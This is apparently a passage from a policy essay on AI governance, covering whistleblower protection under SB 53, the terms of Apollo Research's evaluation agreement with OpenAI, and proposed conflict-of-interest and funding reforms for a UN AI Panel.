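Tenure does little to protect company employees who help evaluators. SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a serious danger to the authorities or to managers who can act on it. METR is a private organisation, so the law would probably not protect an employee who speaks to it. The law might therefore have done little for the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, whichever account of their conduct is right. An explicit right to speak to evaluators the company has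 invited would be a modest addition to the law.

A right to dissent protects experts from colleagues and chairs as well as governments. Members of the Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees vote by name and usually explain their votes in public, so a reader can see that a drug passed by seven votes to six and who voted against it. This makes it harder for a chair to play down a disagreement, but it also exposes each member to pressure from her employer or government. For a panel with members from authoritarian countries, it may be safer to publish the vote count and the reasons without names.

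Third-party evaluators need a similar right against the companies they evaluate. Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, are a recent example. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

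The terms give Apollo less freedom to publish what employees tell it. Apollo may publish information from those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. That protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but an employee's account is most valuable when the company would rather not confirm it. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and OpenAI's choice of assessors, but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

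### Reforms proposed for the UN AI Panel

The Panel could adopt several of these rules before its next report, due in May 2027. Tucker and colleagues make five recommendations and divide them by who can act on them. They think the Panel can decide for itself how it reaches conclusions, what records it publishes and how it presents disagreement. Changes to funding, the management of interests and the secretariat require action by the member states and the UN Secretariat.

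They think publishing declarations is not enough, and want a standing committee on conflicts of interest with rules on recusal, and more attention to balance in the teams that write each part. These measures would help the Panel more than a ban on company employees, because its four members from large American technology companies have seats until 2029. A Google employee could contribute to a chapter on science but stay out of one on developers' safety practices.

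The Panel could do some of this without waiting for governments. Its members could voluntarily publish their declarations and agree on when to leave a discussion, and anyone who refused would stand out. Tucker and colleagues set an example below their article, where Virginia Dignum disclosed that she had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

The proposal to pool contributions would stop donors from tying their money to a particular output. It would do less to reduce the Panel's dependence on donors, since the Panel has named only four and losing any of them would affect its funding. Regular UN funding would be steadier, but it would give more influence to the states that approve the budget. A reserve large enough to pay for finishing a report after a donor withdraws might protect the scientists better than either option, and it would not require renegotiating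 the Panel's mandate.

Tucker and colleagues also raise a problem that no rule about members or donors can solve. The Panel warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but then relied heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. Even experts with no ties can only read what others have measured. The Panel could label each important figure with who produced it and whether anyone independent has repeated it. This would take little effort and would show governments where they need evidence of their own.
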